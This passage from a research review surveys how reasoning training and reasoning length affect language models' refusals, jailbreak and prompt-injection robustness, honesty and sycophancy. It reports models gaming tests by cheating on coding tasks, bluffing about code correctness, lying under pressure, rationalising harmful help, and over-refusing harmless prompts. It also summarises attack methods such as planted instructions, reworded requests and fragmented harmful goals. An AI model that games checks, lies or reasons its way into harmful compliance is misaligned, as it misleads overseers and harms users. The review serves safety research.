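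Findings about SFT may also not carry over to reinforcement learning. According to *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), GRPO on fresh attempts changed the weights of Qwen3-4B in a direction almost perpendicular to the change from SFT. This is weak evidence, because the changes from two reinforcement learning methods were also nearly perpendicular to each other, and unrelated directions usually are in a space with so many dimensions.

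The small model that Lu and colleagues trained on arithmetic would be a good place to look for an answer, because it lost refusals during GRPO alone. Three additions to their experiment could separate the explanations:

1. **Track the refusal signal.** Researchers would train one probe to detect harmful requests and another to separate harmful requests that the model refuses from those that it answers. They would apply both throughout GRPO. Forgetting predicts that the refusal signal weakens as soon as the model has read the request. Suppression predicts that it starts strong and fades in later layers or tokens. Replacement predicts that it stays strong all the way to the answer.
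2. **Swap internal activity.** Copying activity from the SFT model into the GRPO model, one layer at a time, would show where refusals return. Copying in the other direction would test replacement. If part of the GRPO model's activity makes the SFT model comply while its refusal signal stays strong, training has added a push to comply.
3. **Compare relearning with a control.** The SFT data included refusals, so researchers could train a second model without them and give it the same GRPO training. Both models would then receive the same few safety examples. If the model with earlier safety training relearned no faster, little of that training would have survived.

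The experiment would also need a judge that looks for harmful help instead of refusal phrases. Comparing the two branches in the original study would provide a further check, because the safety branch lost far less refusal than the web branch. Any internal change that explains the loss should therefore be much smaller in the safety branch.

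## Does longer reasoning make a model harder or easier to jailbreak?

The before-and-after tests measured how reasoning training, which changes a model's weights, affects refusal. Refusal may also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers, or whether it reasons at all, even when the weights stay the same. Developers and users can often control this by setting an effort level, capping the number of tokens or switching reasoning off. The two effects can differ, since a model might refuse less often after reasoning training but still refuse more often the longer it reasons.

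### OpenAI's case for longer reasoning

The main evidence that longer reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. They had the models reason for longer, just as they would for a hard math problem. They didn't train the models against the attacks, and in the text experiments they didn't warn the models about them either.

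Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker used to try to make it answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another, it had to answer a factual question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word. The attacks included prompts packed with examples of the wrong behavior and an automated attacker that learned from its failures over as many as 25 attempts. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

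These tasks measure whether a model keeps to its instructions under attack, which isn't the same as refusing harmful requests. Two of the team's other tests come closer to measuring refusal. In one, they combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst 10% of its responses to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

In the other, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

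Zaremba and colleagues also report several exceptions:

- **Reworded requests.** When the automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. The team blames the scoring more than the model. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, so an answer could comply with OpenAI's rules and still count as help with the original request.
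- **Very short reasoning.** In some math tests, attacks became more successful as the model went from very little reasoning to slightly more, and only then became less successful. The model may have needed some reasoning just to follow the attacker's instructions.
- **Unusually long reasoning.** At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The team suggests that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. But a confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so this doesn't show that the extra length did the damage.

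Other studies have shown that attackers can also exploit the chain of thought itself.

### The same question for open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason only through SFT on reasoning traces, and others had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The team gave each model a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made the model answer immediately if it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it stopped early.

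Longer reasoning helped on two of three tasks when only the final answers were judged. QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained with reinforcement learning, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success rate at keeping a secret contained in its instructions also rose, from about 60% to 80%.

The third task was refusing harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, and the budget made little difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues say this agrees with OpenAI's findings. It matches OpenAI's test in which an attacker reworded the requests, but not the test with a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks, where o1 became more robust. The SORRY-Bench requests were not disguised by jailbreaks, so extra reasoning may have been less useful for recognizing that they were harmful.

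### Turning reasoning on in Qwen3

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes directly without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes on 1,636 harmful requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off (%) | Unsafe answers, reasoning on (%) | Harmful content in the reasoning (%) | Most effective rewording, off (%) | Most effective rewording, on (%) |
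|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 17.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 92.6 | 98.0 |

The increase for the 8B model falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0535), which fits the flat result Wu and colleagues found for the same model. The effect looks smaller in the two larger models, but Latif and colleagues ran compressed, lower-precision versions of those, so the difference may not come from size alone.

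Mao and colleagues found that larger models also became less safe with reasoning on. They used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and a different judge, Llama Guard 3. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. Qwen trained the 32B model with reinforcement learning and distilled the smaller ones from larger models, so the effect isn't limited to distilled models. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks almost always succeeded more often with reasoning on, in both open and commercial models.

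The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku judged the 8B model's responses, the increase was only 1.7 points across both sets of requests. SORRY-Bench's own judge scored the model as fulfilling 58.6% of that benchmark's requests with reasoning on and 37.1% with it off.

The last two columns of the table, scored by the same SORRY-Bench judge, show how many requests each model fulfilled in whichever of the VibeThinker test's 20 rewriting styles worked best against it. Rewording mattered far more than reasoning. With reasoning off, the 8B model fulfilled 37.1% of the original requests and 92.6% of those reworded in the most effective style, which left little room for reasoning to raise the rate further. For changes of writing style and persuasive rewrites, the judge also read the chain of thought, so some of the remaining difference may come from harmful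 reasoning rather than harmful answers.

Qwen trained these models on different examples for each mode, so switching modes changes more than the amount of reasoning. The examples for one mode may have taught refusal better than those for the other.

### Removing, shortening and lengthening the reasoning

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly varied how long the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 using SFT reasoned. To remove the reasoning, they started each response with an empty reasoning section. To shorten it, they filled that section with a sentence saying the model could answer without much thought. To lengthen it, they made the model keep reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to StrongREJECT's harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard.

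| Distilled model | Normal reasoning | None | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama 70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

All three changes made every model safer, so safety didn't simply rise or fall with the length of the reasoning. Removing the reasoning worked best. Jiang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reconsider a harmful plan, while removing the reasoning prevents the model from developing one.

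On 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, removing the reasoning raised the safe rate from 49–67% to 89–99%, depending on the model. Lengthening the reasoning helped much less, adding 12 points for the smallest model and 2 to 6 points for the others. A 2-point gain is about five prompts.

The near-perfect scores without reasoning are surprising because five of these models had no safety training before distillation. The non-reasoning examples in DeepSeek's data may have taught them to refuse when they answer directly. Normal reasoning would then skip this learned refusal, as the shallow-refusal theory predicts. Some responses scored as safe may also have been useless answers rather than refusals, since Llama Guard flags only harmful content.

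Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because refusals are usually shorter than detailed harmful instructions.

### Harm that the model has to work out

Most safety tests state the harmful goal openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests goals that a model can discover only by combining scattered pieces of information. The researchers split each of 100 harmful requests into incomplete pieces. They presented the pieces either alone or spread through as many as 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked a neutral question about them. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harmful help, so partial help did not count.

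When the context stated a harmful request in full, the 15 models gave safe responses 95 to 100% of the time on average, depending on context length. When they had to infer the goal, the average was 55% without extra text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of context. At that length, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 75 to 82% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 2 to 14%, depending on how the pieces of the request fit together.

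Extra reasoning made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B much safer in this test. With 64,000 tokens of added text, the model was safe 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the added text, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%.

In this test, gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model in the same family, gave harmful help less often at high reasoning effort than at low effort. With 16,000 tokens of context, the share of cases in which it helped without recognizing the danger fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. The share in which it gave a warning but helped anyway fell less sharply, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Extra reasoning could have had the opposite effect, because a model has to work out the harmful goal before it can help with it. But gpt-oss-20B could already piece together harmless goals 95 to 100% of the time at its usual setting, and it often failed to recognize that a goal was harmful.

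This may explain why reasoning helps on some harmful requests and not others. A model can recognize a request for a bomb recipe as harmful at once, so further reasoning adds little except a chance to make excuses for complying, as in self-jailbreaking. When the danger is hidden, a model that doesn't reason enough may never notice it. However, the effort experiment used only the gpt-oss models, and other models might work out the harmful goal and still help with it.

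### Looped models and hidden computation

A model can also do more or less computation without writing out any reasoning. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of weights several times before it produces each token. Whoever runs the model can choose fewer passes, or loops, to save time and money.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, tested how running fewer loops affects safety. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small looped model with extra training for reasoning, normally uses four loops. With two, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. For the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, that share rose only from 3.5% to 5.4% with two loops, but reached 34.4% with one.

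The models still represented whether a request was harmful. A probe on the 1.4B model's internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop as after four (0.967 and 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The later loops seem to turn that recognition into a refusal. At full depth, removing a single refusal direction from the ordinary Ouro-1.4B model cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 13%. After one loop, the refusal direction was still quite different from the one at full depth.

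Azizi and colleagues tested whether any loss of computation would have the same effect. They removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, and found the reverse pattern. With two of its 28 layers removed, the model kept 62.5% of its math accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap, which is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. They also excluded garbled answers from their safety scores, because models often produce nonsense with very few loops. At two loops, 99.2% of the 1.4B model's answers to harmful requests were not garbled, so garbled text doesn't explain the result.

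The experiment shows that running a looped model with less computation than it was trained to use can remove refusals, but not that running it with more would add them.

### Whether the reasoning counts

As with R1 and V3, the results depend on whether the judge reads the chain of thought. When Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead of the final answer, results on every task were worse with longer reasoning budgets. On SORRY-Bench, the share of safe responses dropped by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew.

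They offer a simple argument for why this should happen. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something harmful, then the probability that harmful content appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A longer text can therefore fail more often even if no part of it is more dangerous than before. Assuming a constant minimum risk is too strong, because once the reasoning reaches a refusal, the risk in the rest of it may be close to zero. But this scoring method favors short reasoning even without that assumption, because adding text can never remove harmful content that has already appeared.

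It still makes sense for open models, whose reasoning anyone can read. Wu and colleagues point out that the reasoning matters less when an attacker wants to change the model's final output, as with instructions planted in a document. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside tools during their reasoning, one Phi-4 model avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000.

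The results in *SafeChain* also depend on which parts of a response are judged. Jiang and colleagues scored the reasoning and answer together, which favors responses with no reasoning. When they rated the two separately, 41.1% of the StrongREJECT responses from R1 and its distilled versions had both safe reasoning and a safe answer, and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Judging only the answers would therefore have raised the safe rate to 63.5%. That is still far below the 95 to 99.7% that the distilled models reached without reasoning, so removing the reasoning must have changed the answers too.

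The same is true of Qwen3. Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful. By that measure, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. The rate of unsafe answers alone also rose, but by less.

### Whether the model has a clear rule to follow

Zaremba and colleagues think extra reasoning helps most when a model has a clear rule to apply. "Ignore the text between these tags" leaves little ambiguity, while a rule against helping with crime leaves many borderline cases. The results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. Longer reasoning helped models ignore planted instructions when the prompt explicitly told them to, but it made little difference on harmful requests, which came with no such rule.

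McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a clear rule isn't enough by itself to protect a model. They attacked models that read images, using images altered to make the model repeat an insulting message, and then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. In the model with the most training against altered images, the instruction raised the resistance score from 12.4 to 21.1 (higher means more resistant). In a model with less of this training, the score barely changed (7.0 to 7.2). In a model with none, the attack succeeded outright even with the instruction.

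McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when a model's training has already prepared it for the kind of input an attacker uses. In another test, a reasoning model built on gpt-oss-20B gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. These experiments used altered images, and the test of the added instruction had only two runs per condition, so they are limited evidence about harmful requests in text.

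*SafeChain* only partly supports the proposal. On StrongREJECT, longer reasoning improved safety by 26 to 32 points in the 14B, 32B and 70B models and by 6 to 15 points in the three smaller ones. The larger models were mostly safer to begin with. But on WildJailbreak, the smallest model gained the most.

An unclear rule or poor preparation could explain why extra reasoning fails to help, but neither fully explains why Qwen3's answers became less safe.

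### Whether the safety training covered the reasoning

Extra reasoning helped o1 and gpt-oss the most. Both come from OpenAI, which trains its reasoning models to consider written safety rules before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment. Extra reasoning most clearly weakened safety in Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled models. More time should let a model check its rules more thoroughly if it has learned to do so while reasoning, but a model that has learned only to solve problems may use the time to work out how to fulfill the harmful request. *The Cost of Thinking* gives this explanation some support, because it found that adding safety instructions to a model's reasoning made jailbreaks much less likely to succeed.

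But these model families also differ in size, training data and many other respects. Wu and colleagues included versions of DeepSeek's distilled models that had been fine-tuned on safety reasoning, and they report that changing the reasoning budget made only a minor difference on harmful requests. Safety training that covers the reasoning may therefore raise a model's refusal rate without making longer reasoning any more useful. A better test would train copies of one model with and without safety reasoning and compare them at several reasoning lengths.

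Azizi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by training copies of Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, on the same refusal examples while varying which loops the training applied to. After standard training, which applied only to the final loop, the model refused 98.3% of harmful requests when it ran with one loop, but also 86.5% of harmless ones. When they instead picked a loop at random for each training example, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests and 58.5% of harmless ones. It still refused far too many harmless requests, but it distinguished them from harmful ones better, and its math accuracy with all four loops was the same as before the training.

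The method worked better on Huginn-0125, a looped model built for about 32 loops. After standard safety training, the model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at full depth and 19.4% with four loops. After safety training at random depths, it complied with at most 4.0% at any setting from 1 to 32 loops. In these models, how well refusals held up at a given amount of computation depended on whether safety training had covered that amount. Training refusals at several reasoning lengths might also help models that reason in text, though written reasoning can introduce justifications for complying that a hidden loop does not.

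## Which trained-in behaviors survive and which erode?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions, tell the truth, keep a correct answer when a user objects, and keep a consistent character across conversations. Later training can weaken one of these behaviors without affecting another, and even refusal fades much faster for some requests than for others.

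### Refusing blatant and less obvious harm

Lu and colleagues, whose 1-billion-parameter model came to refuse less often during both DPO and GRPO, measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 blunt instructions to produce harmful content, BeaverTails covers a broader range, and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that share much of their wording with harmless prompts in the same test. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell during DPO. UltraFeedback contains preferences from an AI judge, Chatbot Arena contains votes from people, and Pythia is an older family of open models.

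| Model and preference data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, web branch, UltraFeedback | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B, safety branch, UltraFeedback | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B, web branch, Chatbot Arena | 1.6 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B, safety branch, Chatbot Arena | 1.0 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-1B, web branch, UltraFeedback | 10.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
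| Pythia-1B, safety branch, UltraFeedback | −0.3 | 11.6 | 20.2 |

AdvBench had the smallest loss in every row and XSTest the largest. A developer who tested the first model only on AdvBench would have seen refusal drop by 12 points, compared with 52 on XSTest. Lu and colleagues don't explain this pattern. One possibility is that SFT leaves a model nearly certain to refuse blunt requests but much less certain to refuse milder ones, so the same push toward helpfulness reverses more refusals of milder requests.

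For GRPO, they publish only the average across the three sets. An average loss of 17 points could mean a 17-point loss on each set or a much larger loss on just one. They do note that the web and safety branches differed most on XSTest after GRPO on Countdown, as was the case after DPO, so the losses may have followed a similar pattern. The effect of RLVR was also uneven in Cho and colleagues' 32B Qwen model, which got worse mainly on BeaverTails.

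### The last text in pretraining

The final text used in pretraining affected how much refusal a model kept, although tests before DPO showed no difference. Besides the web and safety branches, Lu and colleagues trained four others on different final texts. After SFT, none of the other five branches refused significantly more or less often than the safety branch. Three runs per branch could miss a small difference, but the safety branch refused slightly less often than the web branch, so a higher starting refusal rate can't explain its advantage.

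The safety text reduced the loss of refusal behavior on all three test sets. Synthetic educational text helped on XSTest and BeaverTails but little on AdvBench. Math text and a second collection of web text with a different quality filter gave no protection. A "normative" collection, which included published rules for model behavior and discussions of alignment, had no consistent benefit. It contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety text probably didn't work by giving the model more refusals to copy.

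The order of the two texts also affected how much refusal survived DPO. When the safety text followed 500 million tokens of filtered web text, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When the safety text came first, refusal fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points.

The benefit shrinks as the final text becomes a smaller share of pretraining. When the final 500 million tokens equaled 1.02% of the preceding training, refusal fell 9.1 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch. At 0.099%, the difference was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and at 0.0125% it was about 0.5. Shortening the text at the early checkpoint also reduced the benefit. There, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

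If the method's effect depends on the share of safety text in the training data, using it at full scale would take far more safety text than Lu and colleagues had. One percent of OLMo-2-1B's 4 trillion pretraining tokens is 40 billion, about 180 times their amount.

The experiments did not identify the cause. In the one pair of runs examined, DPO changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, so the safety branch didn't simply learn less. A probe based on the refusal direction couldn't clearly separate the branches. Only the web and safety branches went through GRPO, so the findings about other texts, their order and their share of training apply only to DPO.

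### Over-refusal

The safety branch kept needless refusals along with useful ones. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and a "hard" set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. During DPO, the safety branch's refusal rate rose relative to the web branch's by 11.3 points on the toxic prompts and 13.5 points on the harmless ones. The safety text therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse, and users probably didn't need some of the refusals that the web branch lost.

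The two effects don't always occur together. With a lower learning rate, the safety branch still kept more of its refusals of harmful requests, but the two branches refused harmless prompts about equally often (51.4% and 50.4%). The two Pythia branches also refused harmless prompts at almost the same rate, about 38%.

There is less evidence on reasoning training. In tests by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, distillation increased over-refusal in the 70B Llama model only slightly, if at all.

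### Instruction following

Reasoning training may also make a model worse at following simple instructions about its answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined 420 math problems with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. They trained four pretrained Qwen models on math using GRPO, SFT on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, or both. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed every instruction. In the last column, GRPO also included a small reward for marking off the chain of thought.

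| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

This is weak evidence of erosion. The starting models had not gone through assistant training and followed all the instructions at most 16% of the time. Most of the changes are also only a few responses. For example, after GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B followed every instruction in 40 responses instead of 42. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 responses to 44, is harder to explain by chance, but SFT lowered its score more than GRPO did.

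Longer reasoning may account for part of the decline in instruction following. Fu and colleagues continued training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B Qwen model with reinforcement learning under different length limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the model's instruction score rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its average math score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With 8,000 tokens, the instruction score fell to 14.3% and the math score rose to 39.8%.

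The models often seem able to follow instructions that they ignore. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the chain of thought, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3% without further training, but its math accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A long chain of thought puts many tokens between the instruction and the answer, and repeating the instruction places it close to the answer again.

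Reinforcement learning can also improve instruction following. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model's own internal signals as a reward for following instructions. They report that the model followed instructions better without losing reasoning ability.

### Honesty

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran one of the few tests of honesty before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on code, as a control experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They started with two versions of gpt-oss-20b that they had trained to follow a written constitution that included an honesty rule. They then ran 50 steps of reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks and restored the tests before grading, so a model couldn't earn the reward by editing them.

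On MASK, a test that pressures a model to tell someone something it believes is false, the lie rate rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one version and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. Harmful actions did not increase in a separate test of agents. Each version had only one training run, so the increase in lying needs to be replicated, but it appeared in both versions and nothing in the reward favored lying.

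The risk is easier to explain when a reward pays for claims that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. Calling it correct always earned a reward $b$. Calling it buggy earned $r$, but only if the model supplied an input that made the function fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, the honest verdict on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average, so it pays better than bluffing when

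$$pr > b$$

One of the models succeeded 73.5% of the time ($p$), so the reward for a proven bug ($r$) had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for saying "correct" ($b$). Across the code, logic and abstention tasks, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. But when the reward for bugs was too high, with $pr$ at three times $b$, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

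Earlier training affected the outcome here as well. In a logic task with the reward slightly below the threshold, a model trained at that reward from the start gave the honest verdict at most 47% of the time after 160 steps. A model trained first with a more generous reward, which was then cut to the same level, stayed honest at least 67% of the time. Ordinary math training has no reward for unchecked claims, and the closest equivalent there is the loss of abstention.

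### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, including OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and in their final form. The study used multiple-choice questions and separated two behaviors that researchers often combine.

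In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version changed its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. Versions that had only been through SFT already did this, so RLVR can't have been the original cause.

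Yao and colleagues also show why the share of changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model prefers answer C to answer B, and a user suggests B. The model's lead for C is

$$\ln p(C) - \ln p(B)$$

and it switches to B only if the suggestion reduces this lead to zero. If later training makes the model more confident, it will switch less often even if suggestions move it as much as before. A fall in sycophancy after reasoning training could therefore reflect greater confidence rather than less deference.

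Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring responses. The covariance formula for safety follows the same logic. A math checker gives no credit for agreeing with the user, so RLVR on ordinary math problems doesn't directly reward sycophancy, though it could still increase it through shared weights.

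Reasoning before answering can change whether a model sides with the user, even without further training. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a chain of thought sometimes corrects a model's initial lean toward the user's view, but it can also strengthen that lean or create one.

Lu and colleagues also looked for broader differences between their branches. They tested sycophancy with opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, but the ranking of the branches depended on whether the researchers scored probabilities or written answers. Tests of persona and values showed no consistent direction either. The final pretraining text may therefore affect refusal without changing a model's values more generally. However, these tests compared branches, so they don't show what GRPO did to sycophancy.

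### Character when training rewards harm

Khursheed and colleagues' main experiment tested whether training a consistent character protects a model from later reinforcement learning that rewards misbehavior. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two served as markers, because gpt-oss-20b doesn't normally have those preferences. The constitutions differed mainly in their justification for the rules. Training combined synthetic documents about the constitution, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a Claude model as the judge.

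The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized them for helping with the same requests in plain form. Halfway through the 120 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten test requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without character training. By the end, the rates were 85 to 91% for the character-trained models and 92% for the model without it, so character training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. Character training with a constitution that lacked the rule against harm delayed it about as much, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

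This training rewarded harm directly, unlike math and code training, so it shows how well character withstands an opposing reward, not how much RLVR erodes it. A control run that left the rewritten harmful requests out of training is closer to ordinary training. In that run, harmful answers to rewritten requests rose only to about 8%, which was gpt-oss-20b's rate before any of this training, and the models still refused plain requests.

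The character-trained models seemed to remember their rules. By the end of training, 92% of their harmful answers followed an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. In one chain of thought, a model dismissed a shiv as just a small weapon. This resembles self-jailbreaking, but here the reward favored harmful answers.

In a second experiment, models were trained with rewards on coding tasks where they could cheat. The character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but on written tasks unlike the training, they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. Their character held up better in situations far from those where cheating was rewarded.

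Ordinary reinforcement learning can weaken one trained preference and leave another almost intact. In the control without rewritten harmful requests, the models still chose the listed cheese 90 to 99.7% of the time, but their preference for American companies fell to between 19% and 89%, depending on the run. The bug-fixing training also reduced that preference, from nearly 100% to 59.5% and 77.0% in the two versions. The study doesn't explain why the two marker preferences differed, and the reason a constitution gave for its rules had little effect.

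Earlier findings on whether character lasts are also mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further reinforcement learning for capabilities, and another in which some effects of alignment text added late in pretraining did not last.

### Traits that reinforcement learning rewards

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested the opposite case, rewarding good behavior, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained for these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety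 and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the earlier gains came from the beneficial rewards rather than the conversations. Those rewards also made the model slightly more likely to refuse in everyday chats, with refusals rising from 1.5% to 2.7%, but instruction following didn't worsen.

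The new traits held up fairly well against both harmful prompting and harmful fine-tuning. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the trait-trained model's average score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's scores on three broader alignment tests by 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for a model that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning.

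That last comparison can't show that the beneficial rewards caused the resistance. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behavior harder to change. If so, RLVR could help preserve whatever behavior a model has when that training ends. Because the experiment rewarded good behavior alongside the usual training, it also doesn't show whether the traits would survive a later stage that rewarded only math or code.

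### Changes by behavior

Changes in the table are in percentage points unless it gives a rate.

| Behavior | Direction of change | Type of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of blatant harm (AdvBench) | Down 2 to 12 in the web branch | DPO | Lu and colleagues |
| Refusal of less obvious harm (XSTest) | Down 16 to 52 in the web branch | DPO | Lu and colleagues |
| Refusal, average of three sets | Down 6 to 18 | GRPO on arithmetic | Lu and colleagues |
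| Refusal of harm reworded as math | Down sharply, with 85 to 91% harmful answers at the end | Reinforcement learning that rewarded harm | Khursheed and colleagues |
| Over-refusal | Up about 1 in everyday chat | Reinforcement learning with 5% beneficial-trait data | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
| Abstention | Down, often to 2% or less | PPO on solvable math problems | Song and colleagues |
| Instruction following | Down 1 to 8, from a low start | SFT on reasoning traces | Fu and colleagues |
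| Instruction following | Down 0.5 to 5, from a low start | GRPO on math | Fu and colleagues |
| Honesty under pressure | Down, with lying up 5 to 7 | Reinforcement learning on bug fixing | Khursheed and colleagues |
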